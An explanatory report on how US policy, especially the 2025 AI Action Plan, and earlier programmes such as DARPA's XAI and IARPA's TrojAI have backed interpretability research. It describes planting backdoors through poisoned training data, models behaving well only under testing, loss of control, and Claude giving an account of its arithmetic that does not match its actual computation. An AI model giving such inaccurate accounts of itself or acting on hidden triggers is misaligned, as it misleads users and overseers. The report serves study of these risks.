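# Government endorsement of interpretability research in AI policy documents

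## What is interpretability, and what counts as a government endorsing it?

Interpretability is research into why an AI system produces the outputs it does, often by studying its internal workings. In July 2025 the White House made interpretability one of the priorities of its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (the AI Action Plan), and in 2026 three US agencies based a research programme called AI Forge on an instruction in that plan. The significance of this backing depends partly on what the researchers are trying to understand, and on why the people who build AI systems do not already understand it.

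### Why a trained network is hard to understand

Suppose a lender decides on loans with an easily understood formula that has three weights. Applicants get 2 points for every $10,000 of yearly income, lose 3 points for every missed payment, and get 1 point for every year in their current job. The lender approves anyone with 10 points or more.

score = 2 × income (in $10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in job

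Someone who earns $40,000, has missed two payments and has held the same job for five years scores 8 − 6 + 5 = 7, and the lender refuses the loan. Anyone can see why from the formula. The missed payments subtract 6 points, and with only one missed payment the score would have been 10, enough for the loan. Anyone can also use the formula to work out decisions for future applicants, because each missed payment always subtracts 3 points, the same number that $15,000 of income adds.

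A neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also uses weights, but it has billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sums (a common one turns negative numbers into zero) and sends the results to the next layer. That function makes the network hard to interpret, because without it all the layers would reduce to one formula like the lender's.

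With even one such step in the lender's formula, the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the application. Suppose years in the job no longer earn points and instead offset missed payments, so that the penalty is 3 × missed payments − years in job, or zero if that is negative. For an applicant with four years in the job, the first missed payment adds nothing to the penalty and the second adds 2 points. For an applicant who started last week, each one adds 3. A patient person can still list the cases when there is one step like this, but nobody can when there are billions of weights.

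Nobody chose the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), by some thirty researchers from universities and AI companies, points out that developers design only the training process, which keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs get better. The model's abilities come out of that process, and in almost all cases the developers do not know how they work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the same account of the company's own model, Claude, which performs billions of computations for every word it writes, using strategies that arrive "inscrutable to us".

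Studying a network's smallest units, its artificial neurons, one at a time mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The larger units that researchers have tried have problems of their own. The solutions that come out of training can also be very unlike human ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned a form of addition where the total wraps around, as on a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, a tool for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. They also mention image models that recognise elephants by the texture of the hide, and fish by the fingers of the angler holding them up. The fish example illustrates the general worry that a model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and that someone who sees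 only the answers may not notice until a photograph has no angler in it.

A system like this is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand what happens in between. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot see its weights because the company keeps them private, a problem that a contract or a law could solve. The company's engineers can look at all the weights and still not know what they do, and solving that problem requires research. The White House was referring to this second problem when it wrote in the plan that the inner workings of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are "poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

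### Two kinds of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI), an older research field that became prominent around 2016, builds systems that can give users reasons for their outputs. Some of this work uses models simple enough to read, like the lender's formula. For large networks, well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP leave the network unchanged and fit an explanation to a single output afterwards.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, and the network turns an applicant down. A tool like LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application (a bit more income, one fewer missed payment), runs each through the network, and fits a small formula to the results, much like the one with three weights. The weights in this new formula show which factor mattered most, in this case the missed payments. That may be just what the applicant wants to know. But the formula is not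 inside the network. It approximates how the network behaves on applications similar to this one, and LIME would fit a different formula for the next applicant.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out what a network's internal parts compute. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes an early definition that compares it to programmers trying to recover human-readable source code from a program only a machine can read. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it.

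Anthropic researchers studied how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is. The model could have memorised the right answer, Austin, since its training text may have contained the same question. The researchers found activity inside the model that represented Dallas being in Texas, and separate activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. To test this, they replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, and the output changed to Sacramento. If the model had only recalled a memorised answer, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

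The same study has a case where the two kinds of explanation come apart. Claude can add 36 and 59 and get 95. When the researchers asked how, they got back the school method, in which one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. When they looked inside, they found two paths running side by side. One produced a rough estimate of the total, and the other worked out exactly what the last digit had to be. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. A chatbot's account of itself is a different thing from a LIME formula, and probably a less reliable one, since LIME at least checks its formula against the network's behaviour. Still, both come after the fact, and neither has to match the computation that produced the answer. (Tracing the computation itself has limits too: even on short prompts, Anthropic's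 method captures only a fraction of it.)

### Three levels of endorsement

A government can endorse interpretability research at three levels: by naming it as a priority, by instructing an agency to act on it, or by awarding money for it.

Naming interpretability as a priority is the form of endorsement that requires the least from a government. The White House's AI Action Plan, for example, includes "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" among the fifteen headings under its first pillar, on innovation. In US policy documents, AI control means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under deliberate attack. A heading like this doesn't oblige anyone to act, but agencies and researchers can learn from it what the White House wants.

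An instruction gives somebody a job. The plan also instructs DARPA to lead a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with CAISI and NSF. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the official guide for researchers who want to join the programme, reproduces this instruction in a footnote. Once DARPA has the job, people can ask what it has done. But an instruction does not have to come with a budget, and an agency could respond to the same instruction with a single workshop or a programme lasting years.

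At the funding level, a particular team gets a grant or contract to do interpretability research. Funding need not come last, since an agency can pay for this research out of its ordinary budget even if no president has mentioned it. A country might therefore have many grants and no stated priority, or a stated priority and few grants.

A legal duty to explain decisions is different from an endorsement of interpretability research. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful" information about the logic behind automated decisions that affect them. This places an obligation on whoever uses the system but does not fund research.

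Four American bodies matter most here:

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US military.
- NSF, the National Science Foundation, is the main US funder of basic research at universities outside medicine.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, helps to write voluntary standards and is the industry's main point of contact in the government.
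- OSTP, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinates federal research policy, and in February 2025 it invited the public comments for the AI Action Plan together with a smaller coordinating office, as the think tank IFP noted in its own submission.

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling government departments to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST's web page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Not every agency has adopted the new term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The AI Action Plan and the first AI Forge guide predate the order and use the old names.

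### What the word means in a policy document

Even a government that explicitly endorses "interpretability" may not mean what researchers mean by it. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK. It found that policymakers often worked from "coarse notions" of what an explanation is, and that even AI standards writers had not agreed on definitions of explainability or interpretability. One EU expert group chose another term, "explicability".

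Some official definitions are confusing even though they are careful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body that houses CAISI, separates three terms in its guidance on AI risk. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Mechanisms therefore fall under "explainability", while "interpretability" concerns the meaning of an output given the system's purpose. This is nearly the reverse of how people who work on neural networks use the two terms. To remedy poor interpretability, NIST suggests telling people why the system made a particular prediction, which is roughly what LIME was built to do.

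Researchers also use the terminology loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many now use even "mechanistic interpretability" for "any inspection of model internals", whether or not anyone works out what the parts do.

DARPA's AI Forge programme uses the word "interpretability" broadly, defining it as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. One research challenge under that definition is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, which is mechanistic interpretability. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, "without access to model internals". A further challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems that outperform human experts, which hardly seems like interpretability. The organisers seem to agree, since the programme's second cycle puts checking scientific results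 under a new heading, AI Assurance.

The difference affects both funding and regulation. A government can spend its whole interpretability budget on studying behaviour from the outside, which may be sensible, without learning any more about how the network works inside. If a law requires only that a system be "explainable", a company can comply with explanations fitted afterwards. These may serve a loan applicant well, but they are much less useful to an inspector who needs to know whether the model will behave differently next year, in a situation it has not encountered before. DARPA warns of a similar danger in its own programme, where automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. Nannini and colleagues add that vague terms leave room for ethics-washing, where an organisation professes a principle and does little about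 it.

### What counts as a development limit

Governments have also received proposals to limit AI development itself. A development limit is a rule or agreement that would stop, slow or set conditions on the training or release of AI systems. Examples would be a ban on training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, or a law that kept a new model off the market until it had passed independent testing.

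Voluntary measures don't count as development limits. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can decline and still release their models, so the order falls outside the definition with either period. If the 30 days had been compulsory, the order would have been a mild development limit. The testing agreements that NIST describes between the center and AI developers are also voluntary, so they fall outside the definition too.

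A legislature could in principle make interpretability the test for a limit on AI development, by forbidding the release of any model whose developer cannot show how it reaches its decisions. The AI Action Plan contains no such rule. It calls for investment in interpretability research but does not make anyone's right to train or release a model depend on the results.

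## What does America's AI Action Plan say about interpretability?

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser. The 23-page plan covers interpretability in one five-sentence paragraph and three bullet points on pages 9 and 10.

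### From poor understanding to wider use

America's AI Action Plan says that people understand little about the inner workings of frontier AI systems. Technologists understand the general principles behind large language models, but when a model gives a certain answer, they often can't say why. That can make it hard to predict what a particular system will do, and so hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security or other work "where lives are at stake". The plan says the United States will be better able to use AI to the full in high-stakes national security work if researchers make fundamental breakthroughs on these problems.

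There is a good argument that explaining a model's outputs helps people predict its behaviour. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to pick out urgent messages from thousands of intercepted ones, and the model does well on last year's messages. It may have learned to recognise urgency from the messages' content, or it may have learned that the urgent ones came from a particular transmitter, in which case it will fail as soon as the enemy replaces the transmitter. The test results would look the same in both cases, but the unit could use an explanation of the outputs to find out which one it has.

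The step from unpredictable to unusable is weaker, because people often use things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects in enough patients. The military was also pursuing AI without waiting for explanations of how it works. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out that the Defense Department had recently announced contracts with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to acquire frontier systems, which suggested an interest in high-stakes uses. Such uses are consistent with the White House's position, since it claims only that unpredictability "can make it challenging" to use AI.

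The conclusion also rests on the assumption that a model will be more usable once people understand it. Researchers might instead discover that the model in the example does rely on the transmitter, and then the unit should stop using the model until someone fixes it. The section recommends no action for that case.

The argument narrows as it goes on. Hospitals are surely places where lives are at stake, but the last sentence of the paragraph mentions only national security. In another section, on getting businesses to adopt AI, the White House blames slow progress in healthcare partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology". It proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly try out AI tools with a regulator's support, and national standards for AI systems, but does not mention interpretability there.

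The section's goal throughout is to increase the use of AI. It does not mention loss of control, the possibility that an AI system will act against people's wishes and they will be unable to stop it. For many AI safety researchers, that possibility is a main reason to study interpretability. The heading includes the word "control", but in the sense of making systems reliably do what people intend, and the paragraph under it is about a tool that might fail at a bad moment.

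The rest of the plan says little more on the subject. The introduction mentions the need to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and a later section covers the risk that powerful models will help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, under that or any other name. It doesn't mention superintelligence either. Mowshowitz nevertheless believes that the plan is an attempt to prepare for AGI "without explaining that it is doing this". The section on weapons and the interpretability paragraph both fit that reading, but the interpretability paragraph could just as well have been written without AGI in mind.

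The stated purpose affects how much understanding is enough. A commander who wants to use a model for one task needs to know that it does that task for the right reasons. Someone who worries about loss of control needs to know whether the model behaves well only while people are testing it, which is much harder to find out and has little to do with any single task.

### Three actions out of 103

The plan then lists three "Recommended Policy Actions". The most concrete is a programme that DARPA is to lead, with CAISI and NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness".

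The White House also wants the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to prioritize fundamental advances in the same three fields. The Action Plan assigns OSTP to publish that plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. Including interpretability there would repeat the endorsement in a document that funding agencies are more likely to read.

The remaining action is a hackathon, in which four government departments, including Defense and Energy, would join NSF and academic partners to invite "the best and brightest" from American universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security vulnerabilities. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* explains that these events are open invitations for outsiders to attack a system harmlessly and report what they find. The Pentagon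 ran one called "Hack the Pentagon" in the last year of the Obama administration. Hackathons are good at finding ways to break a system but less likely to explain why it breaks, so this action has the least to do with interpretability of the three.

Only the DARPA programme has a named lead agency. The Action Plan lists participants for the hackathon but puts none of them in charge, and it names no agency for the item on the strategic plan. Roughly a third of the Action Plan's actions have no lead agency, according to *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation.

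The plan is not an executive order, as Breaking Defense noted, so even its instruction to DARPA is only a recommendation. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes three executive orders that President Trump signed to go with the plan. None of them covers interpretability; they deal with permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and what the White House considers ideological bias in the models that the government buys.

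The section sets no budget or deadline, though Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Paul Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, found no calls for large federal appropriations anywhere in the plan.

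The section on interpretability, control and robustness has three recommended actions, about 3% of the plan's 103 bullet points. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which checked the progress of every recommendation, also uses 103 as the total. Steidler gives the total as 90, and Justin Curl, who sorted the actions by agency, arrives at about 125 to 150, depending on how one treats actions that several agencies share. The innovation pillar has 58 actions in fifteen sections, or just under four each, so this section is close to average in size, though slightly small. Counting bullet points is a crude measure because it gives every action the same weight, including a proposal to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land.

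### The sections around it

The innovation pillar opens with "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Its five actions are more specific than those on interpretability, and four of them name an agency to lead:

- OSTP is to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold back AI.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, is to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.
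- OMB is also to see that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission is to evaluate whether state AI laws get in the way of its own work.
- The government is to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations and orders, and seek to change or cancel any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

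The plan criticizes heavy regulation elsewhere too. The introduction quotes Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. In the pillar on diplomacy, the White House complains that too many international efforts on AI have advocated "burdensome regulations".

The deregulation has limits. The White House accepts that states may pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", though Mowshowitz wondered whether officials would treat any cost at all as unduly restrictive. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this section wiser than the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill. He added that it was hard to find any significant federal AI funding that states could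 lose.

The plan doesn't connect its deregulation to the research. The White House could have kept some rules in place until people understood the models better, but it chose to start removing rules while, by its own account, understanding was poor. The plan does set conditions elsewhere. The government would buy large language models only from companies that keep them objective and "free from top-down ideological bias", and institutions with federal research funding would face an enforced requirement to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. A similar rule that the military could buy only models whose outputs the developer can explain would have excluded every leading company in 2025, so its absence is not surprising. But the plan doesn't propose a weaker version either, such as asking suppliers to report what they know about how their models work.

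The section immediately before the one on interpretability, "Advance the Science of AI", contains a single action. It is to prioritize investment in research into "new and transformative paradigms" that advance what AI can do, and to reflect this in the same strategic plan. That plan will therefore list both making AI more capable and understanding it as research priorities, and the White House does not rank them. The two could conflict, because methods for looking inside today's networks may not work on a new kind of system that replaces them. The American Enterprise Institute article cites a related warning from researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that people may be losing the ability to understand advanced models, because training that rewards only results can push a model's reasoning into shortcuts that humans cannot easily follow.

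The next section, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", has five actions. Evaluations are tests that measure what a model does. In the earlier example, an evaluation would tell the intelligence unit how many urgent messages the model missed, and interpretability research would try to find out why. The plan recommends that regulators explore using evaluations to apply existing law to AI, and that CAISI host meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year. It gives interpretability no similar legal role or schedule. This is probably a fair reflection of the two fields, because an inspector can use a test score today, but there is no agreed way to certify that anyone has understood a model. However, as Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* pointed out, companies were under no obligation to evaluate their models.

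### First reactions

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that expectations had been "rock bottom" and listed the interpretability section first among the parts that drew the most praise. Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all". Bullock listed the section second among his ten highlights and thought each of its three actions seemed useful for the security of frontier AI.

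The warmest response came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, its senior policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, placed the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan and called the opacity of today's models a serious national security risk. Her point about opacity is close to the White House's own argument, but "at the heart" is a generous description of a section with three actions, no funding and no executive order.

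Anthropic, which does interpretability research on its own models, also approved. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it commended the priority given to all three research fields and said it would have liked the plan to do more to require developers to report publicly on their safety testing. The next day the White House published praise from companies and trade groups in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It quoted Anthropic's statement at length but left out the sentence on interpretability. Meta commented on the regulatory environment and Chevron on energy.

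Joe O'Brien of IAPS called the section "great to see" and wanted the funding to extend to topics that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI systems interact. Jenny Marron, also at IAPS, asked whether the plan's security measures would also get executive orders, because agencies that had lost staff and budget would have to choose which tasks to do.

The American Enterprise Institute article counts interpretability among the plan's "high-stakes gaps", even though its writer supports the cuts to red tape. It acknowledges that the White House has recognised the problem, but says the DARPA partnership is a start that "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands". It calls for a dedicated national effort, arguing that a country that speeds up its use of AI must also speed up its understanding of it. The objection about scale is hard to answer from the plan's text, which doesn't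 say how large the partnership will be.

Other critics thought the White House had left out the most important reason for the research. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. O'Brien and a colleague, Oliver Guest, argued that the focus on beating China plays down the danger that powerful AI systems outside human control pose to both countries. They suggested that the two governments could agree to keep features that make current systems easier to control, such as writing out their reasoning in ordinary language. *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), a viewpoint article in Insurance Journal, called the section "commendable as far as it goes" but said it left out AI that reasons in ways no person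 would. The article's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing only against itself and beat the best earlier systems with moves that humans had rarely or never considered. Such models are harder to explain, and the article expects more of them as AI improves.

The same article argues that this research needs public money because it pays less, at least at first, than building more capable systems. Companies do fund some of it, such as Anthropic's work on Claude, but they have an obvious reason to spend more on the models they sell. In July 2025 it was unclear how much the government would add, and Transformer thought it plausible that the commitment would be "little more than lip service".

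## What had US science agencies funded before the plan?

For about eight years before the AI Action Plan appeared, US agencies had been funding research into why AI systems produce their outputs. DARPA, which the White House chose to lead the new work, had finished a four-year programme on the subject. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had taken up a related problem, as had NIST and NSF.

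### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The agency invited proposals in 2016 and started work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) is an insiders' account by David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it.

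DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of images, video and text and recommends items to review. The software raises many false alarms and can perform worse as conditions diverge from its training data, so the analyst has to judge which recommendations to pursue. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a series of missions and needs to understand how it makes decisions to choose its next missions.

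This is close to the argument that the White House made in 2025, when it wrote that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. DARPA's definition of explainable AI already included helping people understand how a system will behave in future. But DARPA focused on the people using the system, while the White House focused on technologists who cannot explain their own models. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted to draw on psychology to produce explanations that work for people.

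They also saw a tension between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain, and the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, were often the least accurate. (They illustrated this with a graph that they called "notional", so it was an impression of the field and not a measurement.) DARPA funded three ways around the problem:

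- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to produce explanations of the first.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with a method that has a readable structure, such as a list of rules.
- **Model induction** leaves the system alone and fits a simpler model to its behaviour, as LIME does.

A second network that writes explanations can go wrong in the same way as Claude's account of its own arithmetic.

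Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure whether an explanation succeeded. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second lasted 30 months.

The teams used very different methods. A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, planned to demonstrate its explanations on simulated driving and the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Charles River Analytics, a company working with two universities, studied how a trained system internally represented concepts that people use, then added and removed those concepts to see how the system's behaviour changed. This broadly resembles the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" inside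 Claude. DARPA was therefore already paying for some work on internal mechanisms, though most of the programme focused on what users would see.

### Whether the explanations helped

Nobody had a way to score an explanation automatically, so DARPA required experiments with people. The Naval Research Laboratory wrote a template for these experiments with four conditions. One group did a task using the new system with its explanations, a second used the same system without explanations, a third got only partial explanations, and a control group used a leading system that could not produce explanations.

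If analysts did better with the explanations than without them on the same system, the explanations had helped. If they did better still with the control system, which gave no explanations, the researchers had perhaps given up too much accuracy to make their system explainable. The teams could measure whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The framework gave "extra credit" for explanations that let users find and correct the system's errors.

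About 12,700 people took part in the studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides that Matt Turek of DARPA presented in July 2021 as the programme closed. About 10,800 of them did an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most participants were therefore probably not analysts or drone operators, which makes the results a less certain guide to how soldiers would use explanations.

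Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that didn't. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and the effort of reading them could make people do worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.

Suppose an analyst's software is right about 95 items out of 100. The explanations are most valuable for the five mistakes, but the analyst doesn't know which five and may have to read all 100. If the task is easy, the analyst would have noticed the mistakes anyway, and if the explanations are tiring to read, the analyst may start to skim. An agency that asked only whether people liked the explanations would have missed these problems, which I think is the best argument for DARPA's decision to run so many user studies.

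Some individual results were encouraging. Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique, checks an image classifier's first guess by comparing the part of the picture it relied on with the evidence it relied on in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and by 1.4 points each on dogs and aircraft. The gains are small, but they count against the idea that explainability must reduce accuracy.

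Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists looking for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Their system explained each decision by showing similar examples from its training data. The radiologists then predicted the system's answer more accurately than the patient's condition. They had learned how the system behaves, as DARPA intended, but being able to predict its diagnosis does not make that diagnosis correct.

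In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021), one research team described its experience with agents trained by reward, the way a program learns a game by playing it. It reported that many agents that seemed to perform well were "extremely brittle" and did not lend themselves to explanation. Explanations also had to fit the scenario closely, so a good one for drone operators would not necessarily help analysts.

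DARPA's explainable AI programme ended in 2021. When DARPA called for proposals, a forum post, *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, noted that the agency had promised a library of software that others could develop for defence or commercial use. That work is now on the XAITK website. The second half of Turek's slides covers a different problem, how to judge an AI's decisions when there is no right answer. The slides propose comparing them with the decisions of trusted people, which doesn't require an explanation of how the AI reached its decisions.

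### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in December 2018. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker could add pictures of tanks marked with a small yellow square, labelled as lorries, to the training data for a vehicle classifier. The trained model would identify ordinary tanks correctly and pass its tests, because the testers wouldn't know about the square. An enemy could then paint the square on a tank so that the system mistakes it for a lorry.

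IARPA's motive for TrojAI was security. It wanted to know whether someone had sabotaged a model, and explaining the model to users was at most a means to that end. This problem resembles the worry that a model might behave well only during testing more closely than XAI's does, although in TrojAI a human attacker planted the bad behaviour.

The two programmes worked together for a time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an XAI tool that let a person look for possible triggers and test them. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did alone. The researchers also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor, so people other than the original attacker can exploit a poisoned model.

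*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which the research, testing and government teams wrote together, describes how the programme shifted in its later years from detecting backdoors to removing or weakening them. The teams say the programme produced benchmark datasets that other researchers now use widely. They also conclude that, after about seven years of work, the problem is still difficult enough to need more research.

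### NIST's four principles

NIST's contribution was a set of definitions, not a programme of grants. It published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as a draft in 2020 and in final form in September 2021. Under the four principles, a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs;
- give explanations that the people who receive them can understand;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it reached the output;
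- operate only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can meet one of these principles and fail another. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 is easy to understand but does not reflect how the model added the numbers. A complete list of the model's weights would be accurate but useless to almost everyone. The principles are voluntary, and they describe a good explanation but not how to produce one for a large neural network. NIST returned to the subject in its 2023 guidance on AI risk.

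### NSF and the safety funders

In February 2023, NSF opened a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF wanted research on AI systems that cope with extreme events, and on ways to monitor them for abnormal or unsafe behaviour. Interpretability was not the main theme, but *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on an effective altruism forum, said that research on transparency was eligible. According to the post, the $20 million call followed a year of negotiation.

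Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Its partner foundation Good Ventures also joined the programme. In 2025 the White House left this concern about risks out of its reasoning, though it had helped bring private money into a federal programme two years earlier.

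In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, a little over half the amount in its call for proposals. Cooper (2024) reported that the money would go to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. NSF has since archived the programme.

The National Deep Inference Fabric is the NSF award with the clearest connection to mechanistic interpretability. "Inference" means running a trained model. Experiments like the Texas and California one require access to the model's internal activity during inference. Academics cannot get this access to commercial models with private weights, and the largest models with published weights need more computing power than most university departments have.

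In May 2024, Northeastern University announced the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*. NDIF runs large models on shared computers so that researchers elsewhere can study their internal workings. The university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* puts the grant at $9 million, nearly as much as all 11 safety projects together. NDIF's computing power comes from Delta, an NSF-funded system at the University of Illinois, and the project is building its user community with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

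In NSF's announcement, David Bau, the computer scientist who leads the Fabric, called the mechanisms behind large language models "one of the most pressing mysteries facing scientists today." That motive is more scientific than military or regulatory. NSF's commitments to the Fabric have grown from about $1.6 million to $6.2 million, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards. The Fabric was just over a year old when the White House published the AI Action Plan.

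### Three strategic plans

Three administrations also published national strategic plans for AI research, and the AI Action Plan calls for a new edition. All three plans treat explainability as a research problem, but they discuss it in different sections and give different reasons for studying it.

| Plan | Where explainability appears | Main reasons for it | Long-term risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Obama) | Under its own heading in the strategy on safety and security | Users such as doctors need reasons for a decision | AI that rewrites its own software |
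| 2019 (Trump) | Under the same heading, with new passages on ethics | The same, plus public trust | The same paragraph as in 2016 |
| 2023 (Biden) | Mainly in the strategy on ethics, without its own heading | Accountability, fairness and users' understanding | Existential risk from artificial general intelligence |

In the 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the Obama administration called explainability "a key research challenge". Its example was a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. The administration also hoped that a "third wave" of AI, able to build explanatory models of the world, would be more capable and generalise better, so it saw explanation partly as a way to make AI more capable. It said it had chosen priorities that industry was unlikely to address.

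The first Trump administration kept the paragraph on explainability word for word in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). It added that growing complexity may make AI decisions harder to explain. The new government programmes it listed included XAI, TrojAI, and a joint NSF and Amazon programme on fairness that covered explainability. The privacy advocacy group EPIC noted in *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) that the update kept all seven of the 2016 recommendations and added one on partnerships.

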